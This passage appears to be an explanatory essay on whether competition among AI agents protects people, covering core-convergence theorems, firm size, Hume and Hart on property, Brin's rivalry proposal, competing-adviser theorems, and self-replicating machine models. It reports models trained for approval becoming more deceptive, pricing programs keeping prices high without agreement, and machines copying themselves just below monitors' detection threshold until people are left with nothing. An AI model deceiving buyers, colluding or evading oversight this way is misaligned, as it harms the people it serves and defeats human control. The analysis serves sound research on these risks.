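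One of Boyd's examples illustrates this with two kinds of trader, called Adas and Bens here. Each Ada starts with 2 units of good x and 1 of good y, and each Ben starts with 1 of x and 2 of y. A trader's value for a bundle is the square root of the product of the two quantities. (The square root ranks bundles in the same order as the product, but makes the values easier to add up.) Without trade, everyone has a value of √2, or about 1.414. In the competitive equilibrium, the goods trade one for one and everyone ends with 1.5 units of each, for a value of 1.5.

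With one Ada and one Ben, the core is wide. They can split a total value of 3, and the only limit is that neither will accept less than 1.414. If Ada bargains hard enough, she gets about 1.586 and Ben gains nothing from the trade.

Suppose a second Ada and a second Ben join, and the Adas still drive a hard bargain, so that each Ben gets v, which is below 1.5, and each Ada gets 3 − v. The two Bens can propose to one Ada that the three of them leave together. They own 4 units of x and 5 of y, worth √20, or about 4.472, in total. Under the existing deal, they get 2v + (3 − v) = 3 + v. All three can do better by leaving whenever 3 + v is less than 4.472, so the Bens can play one Ada off against the other, and the Adas can't hold them below 1.472.

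Larger markets allow larger coalitions of the same kind, in which Bens always outnumber Adas by one. Each increase in size raises the minimum a Ben can end up with.

| Adas and Bens in the market | Least value for each Ben | Gap to the competitive value of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 1.414 | 0.086 |
| 2 of each | 1.472 | 0.028 |
| 3 of each | 1.483 | 0.017 |
| 4 of each | 1.488 | 0.012 |
| 5 of each | 1.491 | 0.009 |

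Adding the first extra pair removes about two-thirds of the gap. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the Bens can't squeeze the Adas either. As more pairs join, the only outcome that no coalition can improve on is the one that gives everyone 1.5.

The general theorem covers any traders whose preferences are continuous, who always want more, and who prefer an average of two equally good bundles to either one. For such traders, an outcome stays in the core at every market size if and only if it is a competitive equilibrium.

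Half of the proof shows that no coalition can improve on a competitive equilibrium, by applying the adding-up argument of the first welfare theorem to the coalition's members alone.

The other half begins by showing that clones of the same trader must do equally well in the core. If they didn't, the worst-treated clones, one of each kind, could leave together and pool their goods. They would have enough to give each of them the average of what their kind had been getting, which they would prefer to their own share.

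The next step concerns an outcome that survives at every size of market, and the exchanges that would make some kind of trader better off than under that outcome. If some mixture of these exchanges balanced, so that the goods given up matched the goods received, a big enough market would contain a coalition with traders in roughly the right proportions to carry them out and leave every member better off. But the outcome survives every coalition, so no such mixture exists. It follows by a geometric argument that there are prices at which every improving exchange costs more than it brings in. At those prices everyone already has the best bundle they can afford, so the outcome is a competitive equilibrium.

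Debreu and Scarf's result is a strong answer to Wiener because it holds however shrewd and selfish the traders are. It doesn't assume that they accept a going price. The competitive outcome arises from their attempts to form coalitions against one another.

Greater intelligence may even help competition work. A market with 30 traders has more than a billion possible coalitions, and people can look into only a few of them. They also face social obstacles. HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wrote in 1974 of "the various barriers on coalition formation existing in society". AI agents that could find partners and draft terms quickly would be closer to the traders in the theorem than people are.

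But the theorem shares two gaps with the welfare theorem. It doesn't show that real bargaining reaches the outcomes that would survive it, and it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for traders who start with little. With many copies of the poor Ada and the rich Ben from the earlier example, the result is the same lopsided split.

### Numbers and ownership

The reply relies on two conditions: there are many traders, and a coalition can use only what its members own. A variation on the game with Ada, Ben and Cass shows that both conditions matter.

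Suppose the three are workers, and any two of them can do a job together that pays 100. One worker alone earns nothing, and adding the third to a pair brings in nothing more. Everyone owns their own labour, so no one can take anything from anyone else. But the payoffs are the same as in the voting game, and whoever is left out can always tempt one of the other two away. The bargaining could stop only if every possible pair were already getting at least 100 between them, which would take 150 in total, and only 100 is available.

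The problem nearly disappears in a large market. With 1,001 workers and plenty of jobs, 500 pairs earn 50,000 and one worker is idle. Paying workers enough that no two could earn more by pairing up would take 50,050. The shortage is only about 0.05 per person, and hardly anybody would change partners for so little.

Having more people doesn't help when a majority can vote to take other people's money. If 1,001 people divide 100 by majority vote, any 501 of them can take all of it. Giving every possible majority as much as it could take would require about 199.8, almost twice the amount available.

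| | 3 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|
| Working in pairs: total available | 100 | 50,000 |
| Working in pairs: total needed to satisfy every pair | 150 | 50,050 |
| Majority vote: total available | 100 | 100 |
| Majority vote: total needed to satisfy every majority | 150 | 199.8 |

Wiener's instability is therefore a real danger in small markets and wherever groups can seize what others own. A defender of his view can then point out that human limits are part of the reason human markets have so many traders and owners in them usually keep what they have.

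### Why firms stay small

The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives a firm a strong reason to keep growing. Since one firm doesn't make everything, something must limit firms' growth. Ronald Coase and others pointed to the difficulty of coordinating a large organisation, and later economists added the costs of passing on knowledge, monitoring staff and running a bureaucracy.

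Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words, whereas AI agents can share information almost instantly. Most people would also rather not work, so employers have to watch them or pay them for results. A firm might be able to design AI agents with no tendency to shirk.

Other factors could have the same effect. A firm can use the data its agents produce as they work to train them further, then copy any improvement to all its other agents. If this keeps lowering costs, the largest producer's advantage grows with its size. An agent trained for one industry may also be useful in another. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many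 industries.

That would undermine the reply from large markets. Debreu and Scarf's theorem describes what happens as a market gains more traders of every kind, but it gives no reason to expect that a real market will gain them. If one firm owned all the x, then however many Bens joined the market, they would still have only one seller to buy from.

This is the most practical form of the argument from human limits, since it doesn't require AI agents to be wicked or even especially intelligent, but it is still a conjecture. Hadfield and Koh note that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. They add that people may find AI agents hard to control, because the agents' workings are opaque and they may not pursue the goals their designers intended. That difficulty would give firms a new reason to stay small.

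Another difficulty comes from Coase, who thought that firms exist because using the market is costly, so a firm's size depends on whether it is cheaper to do a job itself or buy it from somebody else. AI agents could make both cheaper. If they can find suppliers and agree contracts in seconds, small firms may buy services that once only a large firm could provide for itself. Whether firms grow or shrink then depends on which cost falls further, and there is no general reason to expect it to be the cost of doing work inside the firm.

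### Keeping one's word

In the theorem, a coalition carries out whatever its members agree to, but real traders often have to deliver first and hope to be paid. Kenneth Arrow, who had helped to prove the welfare theorem, wrote in 1972 that virtually every commercial transaction contains an element of trust, and certainly any that takes time. He thought it plausible that a lack of mutual confidence explained much of the world's economic backwardness. Two years later, in *The Limits of Organization*, he wrote that people can't easily buy trust, because anyone who has to buy it already doubts what they are getting.

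Arrow's remark extends the problem from villains to ordinary business. Contracts can't cover everything, and suing over a small loss costs more than it recovers. A good deal of trade therefore relies on the conscience and fear of disgrace that restrained Smith's merchants and Wiener's villagers. Only formal penalties can deter an agent that feels no shame and that nobody will recognise next week.

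Software may have substitutes that people lack, though. Hadfield and Koh describe research on agents that can read each other's source code before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. Purely selfish people who play only once therefore have no reason to cooperate. A program, however, can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise betray it". When two copies of it meet, they both cooperate without needing a conscience or a reputation, and neither owner can gain by rewriting the rule.

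This would repair trade between agents, but it could also make their coalitions harder to break. Wiener's players keep betraying one another because they can't rely on promises, and these betrayals benefit customers when the players are rival sellers. Agents that could make binding promises might hold a price-fixing ring together far longer than Smith's merchants could. In experiments, pricing programs have already kept prices above the competitive level without making an agreement. Wiener may have worried about the wrong danger here, since a lasting alliance could harm outsiders more than one that collapses.

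### Property among unequals

It is harder to say whether the second condition, that a coalition can use only what its members own, would hold for AI agents. The theorem assumes ownership. Two philosophers who tried to explain why people respect property both traced that respect to facts about human beings that might not be true of AI agents.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that rules of property exist because they are useful, and that they are useful only between certain extremes. If everything were as plentiful as air, no one would bother dividing it up. If everyone cared about others as much as themselves, no one would need fences. In a shipwreck or a famine, the rules give way to self-preservation, and a decent man who falls among ruffians has to look after himself. In ordinary life, between these extremes, goods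 are scarce but work produces more of them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn that they benefit from dealing fairly.

Hume then imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He says the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Society, in his view, "supposes a degree of equality". The philosopher Annette Baier stresses in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures can obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position. For Hume, being able to reason and feel wronged isn't enough to bring them under the rules of justice.

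Hume applies the idea to animals, and then to people. Europeans, he writes, imagined themselves to be that far above the "Indians" and threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men have the strength to keep up this tyranny when they are united, but he thinks women commonly manage to break up the alliance. In both cases the weaker side consisted of ordinary human beings, and the stronger side's power came partly from acting together.

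If AI agents became much stronger than people, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures. They might still be treated well, but only as long as the agents chose to be kind. The agents might well have rules of property among themselves, since they would be roughly equal and would find such rules useful. Hume says that the rules of justice spread from families to societies, and from one society to others, only as far as they are useful. Nothing in his account guarantees that rules made by strong agents for their own convenience would extend to people.

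The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), makes a similar list. He asks which facts about people give them a reason to have rules against violence and theft, assuming that they want to survive:

- People are vulnerable to attack.
- They are approximately equal, so that nobody can dominate the others for long without help.
- Their altruism is limited. Angels wouldn't need rules, and devils who would destroy others at any cost to themselves couldn't be held to them.
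- Resources are limited, and crops won't grow unless the land is safe from intruders.

Hart calls these truisms, but he doesn't think they are necessary truths. He mentions animals whose shells make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and says that human vulnerability "might one day be" otherwise.

Some of Hume's conditions could fail for AI agents while others still hold. An agent with backup copies in several countries is hard to injure, and a system that runs as a million copies has no rough equal among individual people. How far it cares about others depends on its training. Scarcity would remain, because agents need electricity, computer chips and land to put them on. By Hume's reasoning, scarcity combined with such unequal power is the case to worry about, because the strong would still want what the weak own and would have less reason to leave it alone.

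One objection is that people already live alongside banks and armies, which are far stronger than any one person, yet many keep their savings and their homes. Hart's account can explain this. He says a society can't coerce those who break its rules unless enough others cooperate voluntarily, and even a powerful organisation needs clerks, soldiers and customers who go along with it. These people are roughly equal as individuals, have some sympathy for their neighbours, and can refuse. An organisation staffed by AI agents would need far fewer people to go along with it, so people's refusal would do less to stop it.

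## The view that rivalry among AI systems protects people

If clerks and soldiers can no longer restrain a powerful organisation by refusing to work for it, rival AI systems might restrain it instead. On this view, many competing AI systems are safer for people than a single one, even if none has quite the same goals as people.

### Setting machines against each other

The novelist David Brin writes in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that priests and philosophers spent thousands of years telling powerful people to behave well, and that the worst of those people ignored them. He expects little more from ethical rules built into machines, since a clever enough AI would learn to argue its way around them like a lawyer. He also doubts that societies would accept bans or tight regulation unless a disaster pushed them to.

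In Brin's account, accountability to rivals and victims is what finally limited kings and lords. He says it works, though imperfectly, in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. A scientist can make a career by finding the mistake in a rival's paper, and a defence lawyer is paid to find weaknesses in the prosecutor's case. Brin's remedy for one AI system that grows too powerful is therefore more AI systems. Contrary to Wiener, Brin thinks competition corrects its own disturbances, much as an ecosystem recovers after one species multiplies out of control.

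He sets several requirements:

- The systems are independent of one another.
- They are roughly equal, so that none can ignore the rest.
- They gain something by holding each other to account.
- The contest is open and fair, and people can see how the systems work. Secret projects worry him most, and his example is the trading software of Wall Street firms.

Accountability also requires knowing which system did what. This is harder with software than with companies, because a program can run as a thousand copies or be relaunched under a new name. Each system would need a lasting identity that others could link to a record of its actions.

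Brin adds that rival AI systems might want people as allies, because people would still have resources that could determine which system wins. People would fall for some of the systems' tricks, but a competitor would have reason to warn them. He admits that this "sounds iffy".

History supports Brin's requirements better than it supports rivalry alone. Feudal Europe had plenty of rival lords, many of them about equally strong, but their rivalry did little for the peasants. Brin calls those lords tyrants and says people escaped them by making competition wider and fairer. Laws, voters and judges did much to bring that about, and somebody would have to do the same for AI systems. Brin says the arrangement is difficult to set up, and it would fail if the systems found it more profitable to side with each other.

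### A theorem about biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a precise version of the claim for advice. A user, here called Ada, has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know. Several AI providers know things that would help her. Each provider cares about what she does, but may not want what she wants. The game has five steps:

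1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at any point in any conversation. This stands for training a model and releasing it.
2. Ada learns the rules, then decides how to question the models and how to use their answers.
3. Chance settles the facts. Ada sees some of them and the models see others.
4. Ada talks to each model separately for a fixed number of rounds. She can use one model's answer to question another.
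5. Ada acts. Her action and the facts determine how well she and each provider do.

The main condition is that some weighted average of what the providers want comes close to what Ada wants. No single provider has to come close, and nobody has to know the weights. Write u(a, y) for the value to Ada of taking action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the value to provider i. There must be nonnegative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and every set of facts.

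The theorems describe a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its rule alone. In the first, Ada's expected value in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, as long as such a provider could lead her to the best action. The second removes this condition, but Ada must test all the models beforehand and then use only the one that serves her best. The third covers a less careful Ada, who reports her honest beliefs and sometimes picks a slightly worse action. Her guaranteed value is a little lower, and the theorem assumes that her information and the models' information largely overlap.

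### Two pairs of medical advisers

Suppose Ada needs one of two drugs, X or Y, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right drug is worth 4 to her and the wrong one 0. Each drug's maker runs an AI adviser that can identify the right drug. An adviser's payoff is the value Ada gets, plus 6 if she takes its maker's drug.

| Right drug | Ada takes | Ada | Adviser X | Adviser Y | Advisers' average |
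|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| X | Y | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Y | X | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | Y | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Each adviser does better when Ada takes its own drug, even if it's the wrong one, because 6 is more than 4. But the advisers' average is always Ada's value plus 3, so the two biases cancel and ε is zero.

Suppose both advisers always recommend their own drug. Ada learns nothing from them and takes X. She is right half the time, for an expected value of 2, while adviser X averages 8 and adviser Y averages 2. If Y's maker replaced its adviser with an honest one, Ada would follow it and both advisers would average 7, so Y's maker has a good reason to switch. The same reasoning applies whenever Ada expects less than 4. The advisers' payoffs then average less than 7, so at least one adviser gets less than 7 and would gain by becoming honest. The general proof adds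 the weights and ε to this argument.

In the second case, Ada is already having a treatment and asks two advisers whether to stop or continue for another month. Again the right choice is worth 4 to her and the wrong one 0, and stopping and continuing are equally likely to be right. But both makers charge by the month, so one adviser gets an extra 6 if she continues and the other an extra 8. Since weights can't be negative, any weighted average of the advisers' payoffs still includes an extra 6 to 8 for continuing. Adding a constant doesn't remove this bias, because it changes the value of stopping and continuing equally.

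The smallest possible ε is 3, so the theorem guarantees Ada only 4 − 6 = −2, which is less than she'd get by always choosing wrongly. Neither adviser has a reason to become honest. If both tell her to continue and she does, the less biased one averages 8, but it would average only 7 if it were honest. Adding a hundred more advisers paid by the month wouldn't help her. The same problem arises with chatbots if every provider earns more the longer people use its chatbot.

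The first case also depends on Ada needing one of the two drugs. Collina and colleagues give advisers sponsored by drug companies as an example of biases that cancel exactly. But if the best treatment might be no drug, these biases don't cancel, because every drug company gains when she takes something. An adviser run by a health insurer, which saves money when she takes nothing, could offset that shared bias. For competition to protect Ada, there must be providers with an interest on each side of her decision, and having many providers doesn't ensure that.

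### How far the theorem reaches

Consulting several advisers isn't enough either, unless they respond to one another. In an example from the same paper, a judge faces a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. A right verdict is worth 2 to her and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer passes off half of the guilty as innocent. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer, whereas full information would give her 2.

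More hopefully, providers may all try to serve Ada but err in different directions. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of models will satisfy the condition. By the paper's formula, about 415 models are enough to do so with 95% probability when there are ten actions, ten possible states of the facts, values between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.1. Far fewer than 415 companies train leading models, and models trained on similar data probably share some of their errors.

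The researchers tested the condition by checking whether a weighted combination of models matches a person better than the best single model. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the combination of 100 simulated advisers cut the average squared error by about 52%, and on film ratings by about 71%. An unweighted average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. On opinion polls, weighted combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model.

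In small simulated games with up to six advisers, the user never did worse than the minimum the theorem guarantees and often did better. Adding a second adviser usually helped her considerably.

The tests of the condition are encouraging but weak. The advisers for ethics and films were language models given reworded instructions, and in the ethics test a language model also played the person. The tests also measure average error, whereas the condition as stated must hold for every action and every set of facts. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. They acknowledge that such equilibria are hard to compute and that their user, the opposite of Wiener's fool, draws perfect conclusions from what she hears.

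Their model also has only one user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things. If providers can tailor a model to each user, a similar condition protects every user in every equilibrium. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there are equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful, because a provider may withhold information from all its users to stop some of them acting on it. This complicates Brin's argument, because outsiders can inspect one public model more easily than many private ones.

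### Training models to win

In these theorems, providers care about what Ada does. Many real sellers care mainly about being chosen, and they learn from experience what gets them chosen. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what that learning does to language models. (The name refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that push everyone to sacrifice what they value.)

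Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who compared two messages at a time, gave their thoughts and picked one.

One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, then compared each message with its source and checked for false or harmful content.

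The results for text feedback are below. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
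| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also rose in both models. In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

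The paper's abstract makes the effect seem larger and more consistent than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its election figures also come from different models. The 14.0% rise is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. By contrast, Qwen's deceptive social media posts nearly tripled.

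El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The models still became more persuasive, and both populism and sales misrepresentation still rose. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

The experiment also contains less rivalry than its title suggests. During training, each model's drafts competed only with one another, so a monopolist that wanted approval could have learned the same habits. One of Brin's requirements is that rivals be rewarded for exposing each other's false claims, and the experiment offered no such reward. El and Zou have therefore shown what can happen when models learn from approval alone. A lot of advertising fits that description, but the experiment doesn't test the arrangement Brin wants.

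### Would customers who check make a difference?

The simulated customers saw the pitches but could not find out what the watch case was made of. Real people were in much the same position when El and Zou asked them to compare product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that people would stay loyal to a seller who had deceived them. El and Zou suggest that real users may know enough to punish fabrication.

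Simulated customers may also be too easy to please. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites work in which the simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

Other experiments from 2026 are relevant but don't replicate El and Zou's. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents that pursued their own gain more strongly also deceived more, though nobody rewarded deception itself. An ordinary language model acting as a judge could detect the deception, which suggests that a buyer's software could too. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that in single-round contests, explicit permission to deceive made bidding agents lie more but not win more often. That result may not hold for agents that have learned which lies work.

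Some biases are easy to correct. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gave eight language models a reason to mislead the person they were advising. Left to themselves, the models mostly reported the truth plus a fixed amount. If the true figure is 20 and the bias is 5, such an adviser reports 25, and anyone who knows the bias can subtract it. The experiment didn't cover situations in which being vague would have served the adviser better. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were harmful.

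Customers who check claims could change a seller's behaviour. Suppose a false claim earns an extra 10 from a customer who doesn't check it, and costs 30 in lost business from one who does. Lying is profitable only if fewer than a quarter of customers check. If more than a quarter do, a seller that learns from its profits will learn to drop the claim.

But this works only for claims that customers can check. Ada can see what a watch case is made of when it arrives, but she may never find out whether her last month of treatment was necessary. Populist rhetoric often contains no factual claim to check. A seller training against careful customers would probably drop only the lies those customers catch. Using software to check claims doesn't entirely solve this because, as El and Zou point out, sellers can then train their models to persuade the buyer's software.

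Careful customers also protect careless ones, as long as the seller can't tell them apart. If a third of buyers check and everyone sees the same pitch, the seller in the example does best by being honest with everybody. A seller with a profile of each buyer can be honest with that third and lie to the rest. Personalised models helped users in the extended theorem because every user there compared the models perfectly. Among real customers, personalisation could remove the protection that careless buyers now get.

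## The view that competition favours machines that serve themselves

Sellers who learn from their profits keep whatever habits make money, even if nobody chose those habits deliberately. Alchian argued that markets weed out unprofitable firms in the same way, but his firms still needed customers to survive. A machine that can build other machines may not need customers. If it uses more of its output to copy itself than its rivals do, its kind will become more common, even though it gives people less. On this view, competition favours whatever reproduces fastest, which may not be what people value.

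In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) put this argument into a standard economic model, with price-taking firms and markets that clear. They conclude that unless buyers can tell exactly how a machine will behave, the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume.

### Machines that build machines

The model has two inputs, hardware and electricity. Firms can turn each unit of output into one unit of either new hardware or a consumption good. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. Each round, the economy has to replace all the hardware it uses, and people get what is left.

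Ely and Szentes don't specify a production function, but a simple one shows the pattern. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity and H machines together produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output.

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

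People do best with 100 machines. With 300, the economy produces more than ever, but all of it goes into replacing the machines.

In the benchmark case, the firms' owners decide how to divide the output. Hardware and the consumption good must then sell at the same price, since otherwise every firm would make only the more expensive one. With that price set at 1, electricity in the example also costs 1 per unit. Each of the 100 firms buys one machine and one unit of electricity, produces 2 units of output, sells one as hardware and one as the consumption good, and breaks even. People get the full 100 units, and the first welfare theorem holds.

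Ely and Szentes then let software make that decision. Each machine's software contains a number, h, which is how many new machines the machine builds before it makes anything for people. The software also installs a copy of itself on each new machine. Owners still decide how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it, which Ely and Szentes regard as a best case for people.

The efficient machine has h = 1, which means it replaces itself and then makes consumption goods. A hundred machines with h = 1.05 would build 105 copies of themselves and leave people 95 units of these goods instead of 100.

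Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if machines with a different h cannot spread when copying errors introduce a few of them, too few to affect prices. Ordinary machines exactly replace themselves, so the newcomers spread if each leaves more than one descendant on average.

A small advantage in copying compounds over generations. If nothing holds it back, a variant that makes 1.05 copies for every one the others make becomes ten times as common relative to them in about 47 generations. If it started as one machine in a thousand, it would then be about one in a hundred. People would have lost only about 0.05% of their consumption, probably too little for anyone to notice.

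### What buyers can see

Suppose first that buyers can tell exactly which software a machine runs, so each type has its own price. An efficient equilibrium can then be stable. If machines with h above 1 have a price of zero, a firm that runs the 1.05 variant earns 0.95 from consumption goods and nothing from the copies, but pays 1 for electricity. The firm is better off leaving the machine unplugged, so the variant disappears.

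Transparency doesn't guarantee this result, though. Suppose every machine sells for 1, whatever its software. A firm running the 1.05 variant now earns 0.95 from consumption goods and 1.05 from the copies. It breaks even like every other firm and has no reason to unplug the machine, so the variant spreads. Either set of prices can sustain itself, because a machine's value depends on what the next buyers will pay for its copies. Ely and Szentes prove that a stable efficient equilibrium exists, but not that a market would reach it.

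If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. The 1.05 variant then spreads through an efficient economy, as would any other variant that makes more than one copy. The only stable equilibrium is one in which every machine prioritises copying over everything else. In the example, there are then 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity and just enough output to replace itself, which leaves nothing for people. A variant set to make more copies would not have the output to do so, and one that made consumption goods before fully replacing itself would die out.

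Owners keep running such machines because machines and electricity are both free in this equilibrium, so they lose nothing by doing so. A firm that wanted a machine that serves people couldn't find one, because none exists and the firm wouldn't recognise it if it did.

The last case, which Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic, lies between these two. Buyers see a reading of how many machines the seller's machine built, with a random error of at most a in either direction. With a = 0.1, an ordinary machine, which builds one machine, gives readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A variant that builds 1.01 machines gives readings between 0.91 and 1.11, so buyers can distinguish it from an ordinary machine only when the reading is above 1.1.

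Ely and Szentes's Theorem 3 shows that if the readings contain any error, however small, the efficient equilibrium is unstable, and in the only stable equilibrium humans consume nothing.

### Why prices miss small changes

The proof gives the market every advantage. Suppose buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine whose reading is too high to be normal. A variant that makes h copies then has, on average,

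h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The variant spreads if this number is above 1.

Equation 9 in the paper shows how the number changes as h rises:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, which measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from a higher chance of detection. When h is just above 1, the variant almost always passes, so the first term is close to 1. The second is close to zero, because only an error near its upper limit would expose the variant, and errors that large are very rare. A machine can therefore make slightly more than one copy with almost no risk of detection.

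Suppose errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, and none exceeds 0.1 in either direction. The table shows what happens to four variants.

| Copies made | Chance of an abnormal reading | Copies that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 |

The variants that make more extra copies die out, but the last two spread. Halving the number of extra copies halves a variant's advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter. The expected penalty therefore shrinks faster than the advantage, so a variant that makes few enough extra copies always gains more than it loses.

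The theorem doesn't specify how fast this happens, and the speed depends heavily on how precise the readings are. In the example, the 1.01 variant needs about 466 generations to gain tenfold, compared with 47 for a 1.05 variant that nobody checks. If the readings were ten times as precise, the most successful variant would make about 1.0001 copies and need roughly 46,000 generations. If a generation of machines lasted a year, somebody would probably notice in time.

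The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely, instead of becoming rarer towards the limits. The 1.01 variant then has a 5% chance of an abnormal reading and leaves only about 0.96 surviving copies. Every other variant above 1 fails too, as long as buyers scrap what they catch. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the error has a continuous density. The assumption is reasonable, because many real measurements have errors that become rarer towards the limits, but "however precise" holds only for errors of that kind.

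### Changing the rules of reproduction

In the model, nobody can modify the software, and each machine installs its own. These two assumptions contribute as much to the bad outcome as poor monitoring does.

If owners decide what a machine builds, the economy returns to the benchmark case and is efficient again, even though the technology is the same. But owners must be able to enforce the decision. If an owner orders one new machine for every old one and the software builds 1.05, the inefficiency comes back.

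Under a law against self-copying, new hardware would leave the factory without software, and its buyer would install an approved version. A faulty machine might still build 1.05 machines, but they would run the approved software, so the fault would disappear when the original machine stopped running. New errors would waste a little output each round without accumulating. The law would need licensing and inspection to enforce it, and it would not fix a flaw in the approved version.

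Software is easier to copy exactly than DNA, and exact copying would produce no accidental variants. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that it isn't clear where the variation in AI systems would come from. Developers are one obvious source, since they release altered versions all the time. Some of those versions might have traits that help them spread, even if nobody intended it.

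Exactness also lets buyers compare two files bit by bit, without understanding either, and refuse any machine whose software doesn't match a version with a good record. In the model, buyers who can't tell what a program does also can't tell whether it is the same program as last year's. In practice, it is often much easier to check whether a program has changed than to work out what it does. The check becomes harder when machines keep learning on the job, because then they all differ from the original, mostly for innocent reasons.

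Owners could also retrain machines, or wipe them and reinstall the original software. Suppose they do this to 5% of machines in each generation, chosen at random. The variant that averages 1.05 descendants per machine would then average 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 and slowly disappear. Variants with a smaller advantage would disappear faster.

Random wiping therefore works best against the small changes that inspection misses, so the two methods complement each other. With the readings in the table, no variant can leave more than about 1.005 surviving copies. Wiping one machine in a hundred would lower that to about 0.995, and no variant could invade. The remedy is cheap, but it requires a trustworthy original and owners who will bear the cost. A single firm gains little by wiping its own machines if its rivals don't, so the market might produce too little wiping.

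### Competition without faulty copies

Other writers have reached similar conclusions without assuming that machines miscopy their own code. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a population of digital minds, some of which spend time on humour, love, games and art, as people do, while others only work. In human history these activities may have helped people to find partners and allies, but they might bring no such advantage in a digital economy. If copying minds also pushed wages down to the cost of running a worker, minds that spent anything on pleasure would fall behind those that only worked.

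In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until no conscious beings remain. Both scenarios end with a productive economy that contains little of value. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits evolution favours. His case depends on the guess that the things people value in life will stop giving a competitive advantage. He has no data on this because no population of such minds has ever existed.

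The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the argument to companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his stories, firms adopt software that can do the work of managers. Those that automate more outpace the rest and increasingly trade with one another, because automated firms respond faster. Together they form what he calls a production web, which can supply all its own needs and grows until it uses up resources that people need to stay alive. Critch's main point is that no single person or machine causes this, since if one company held back, another would take its place.

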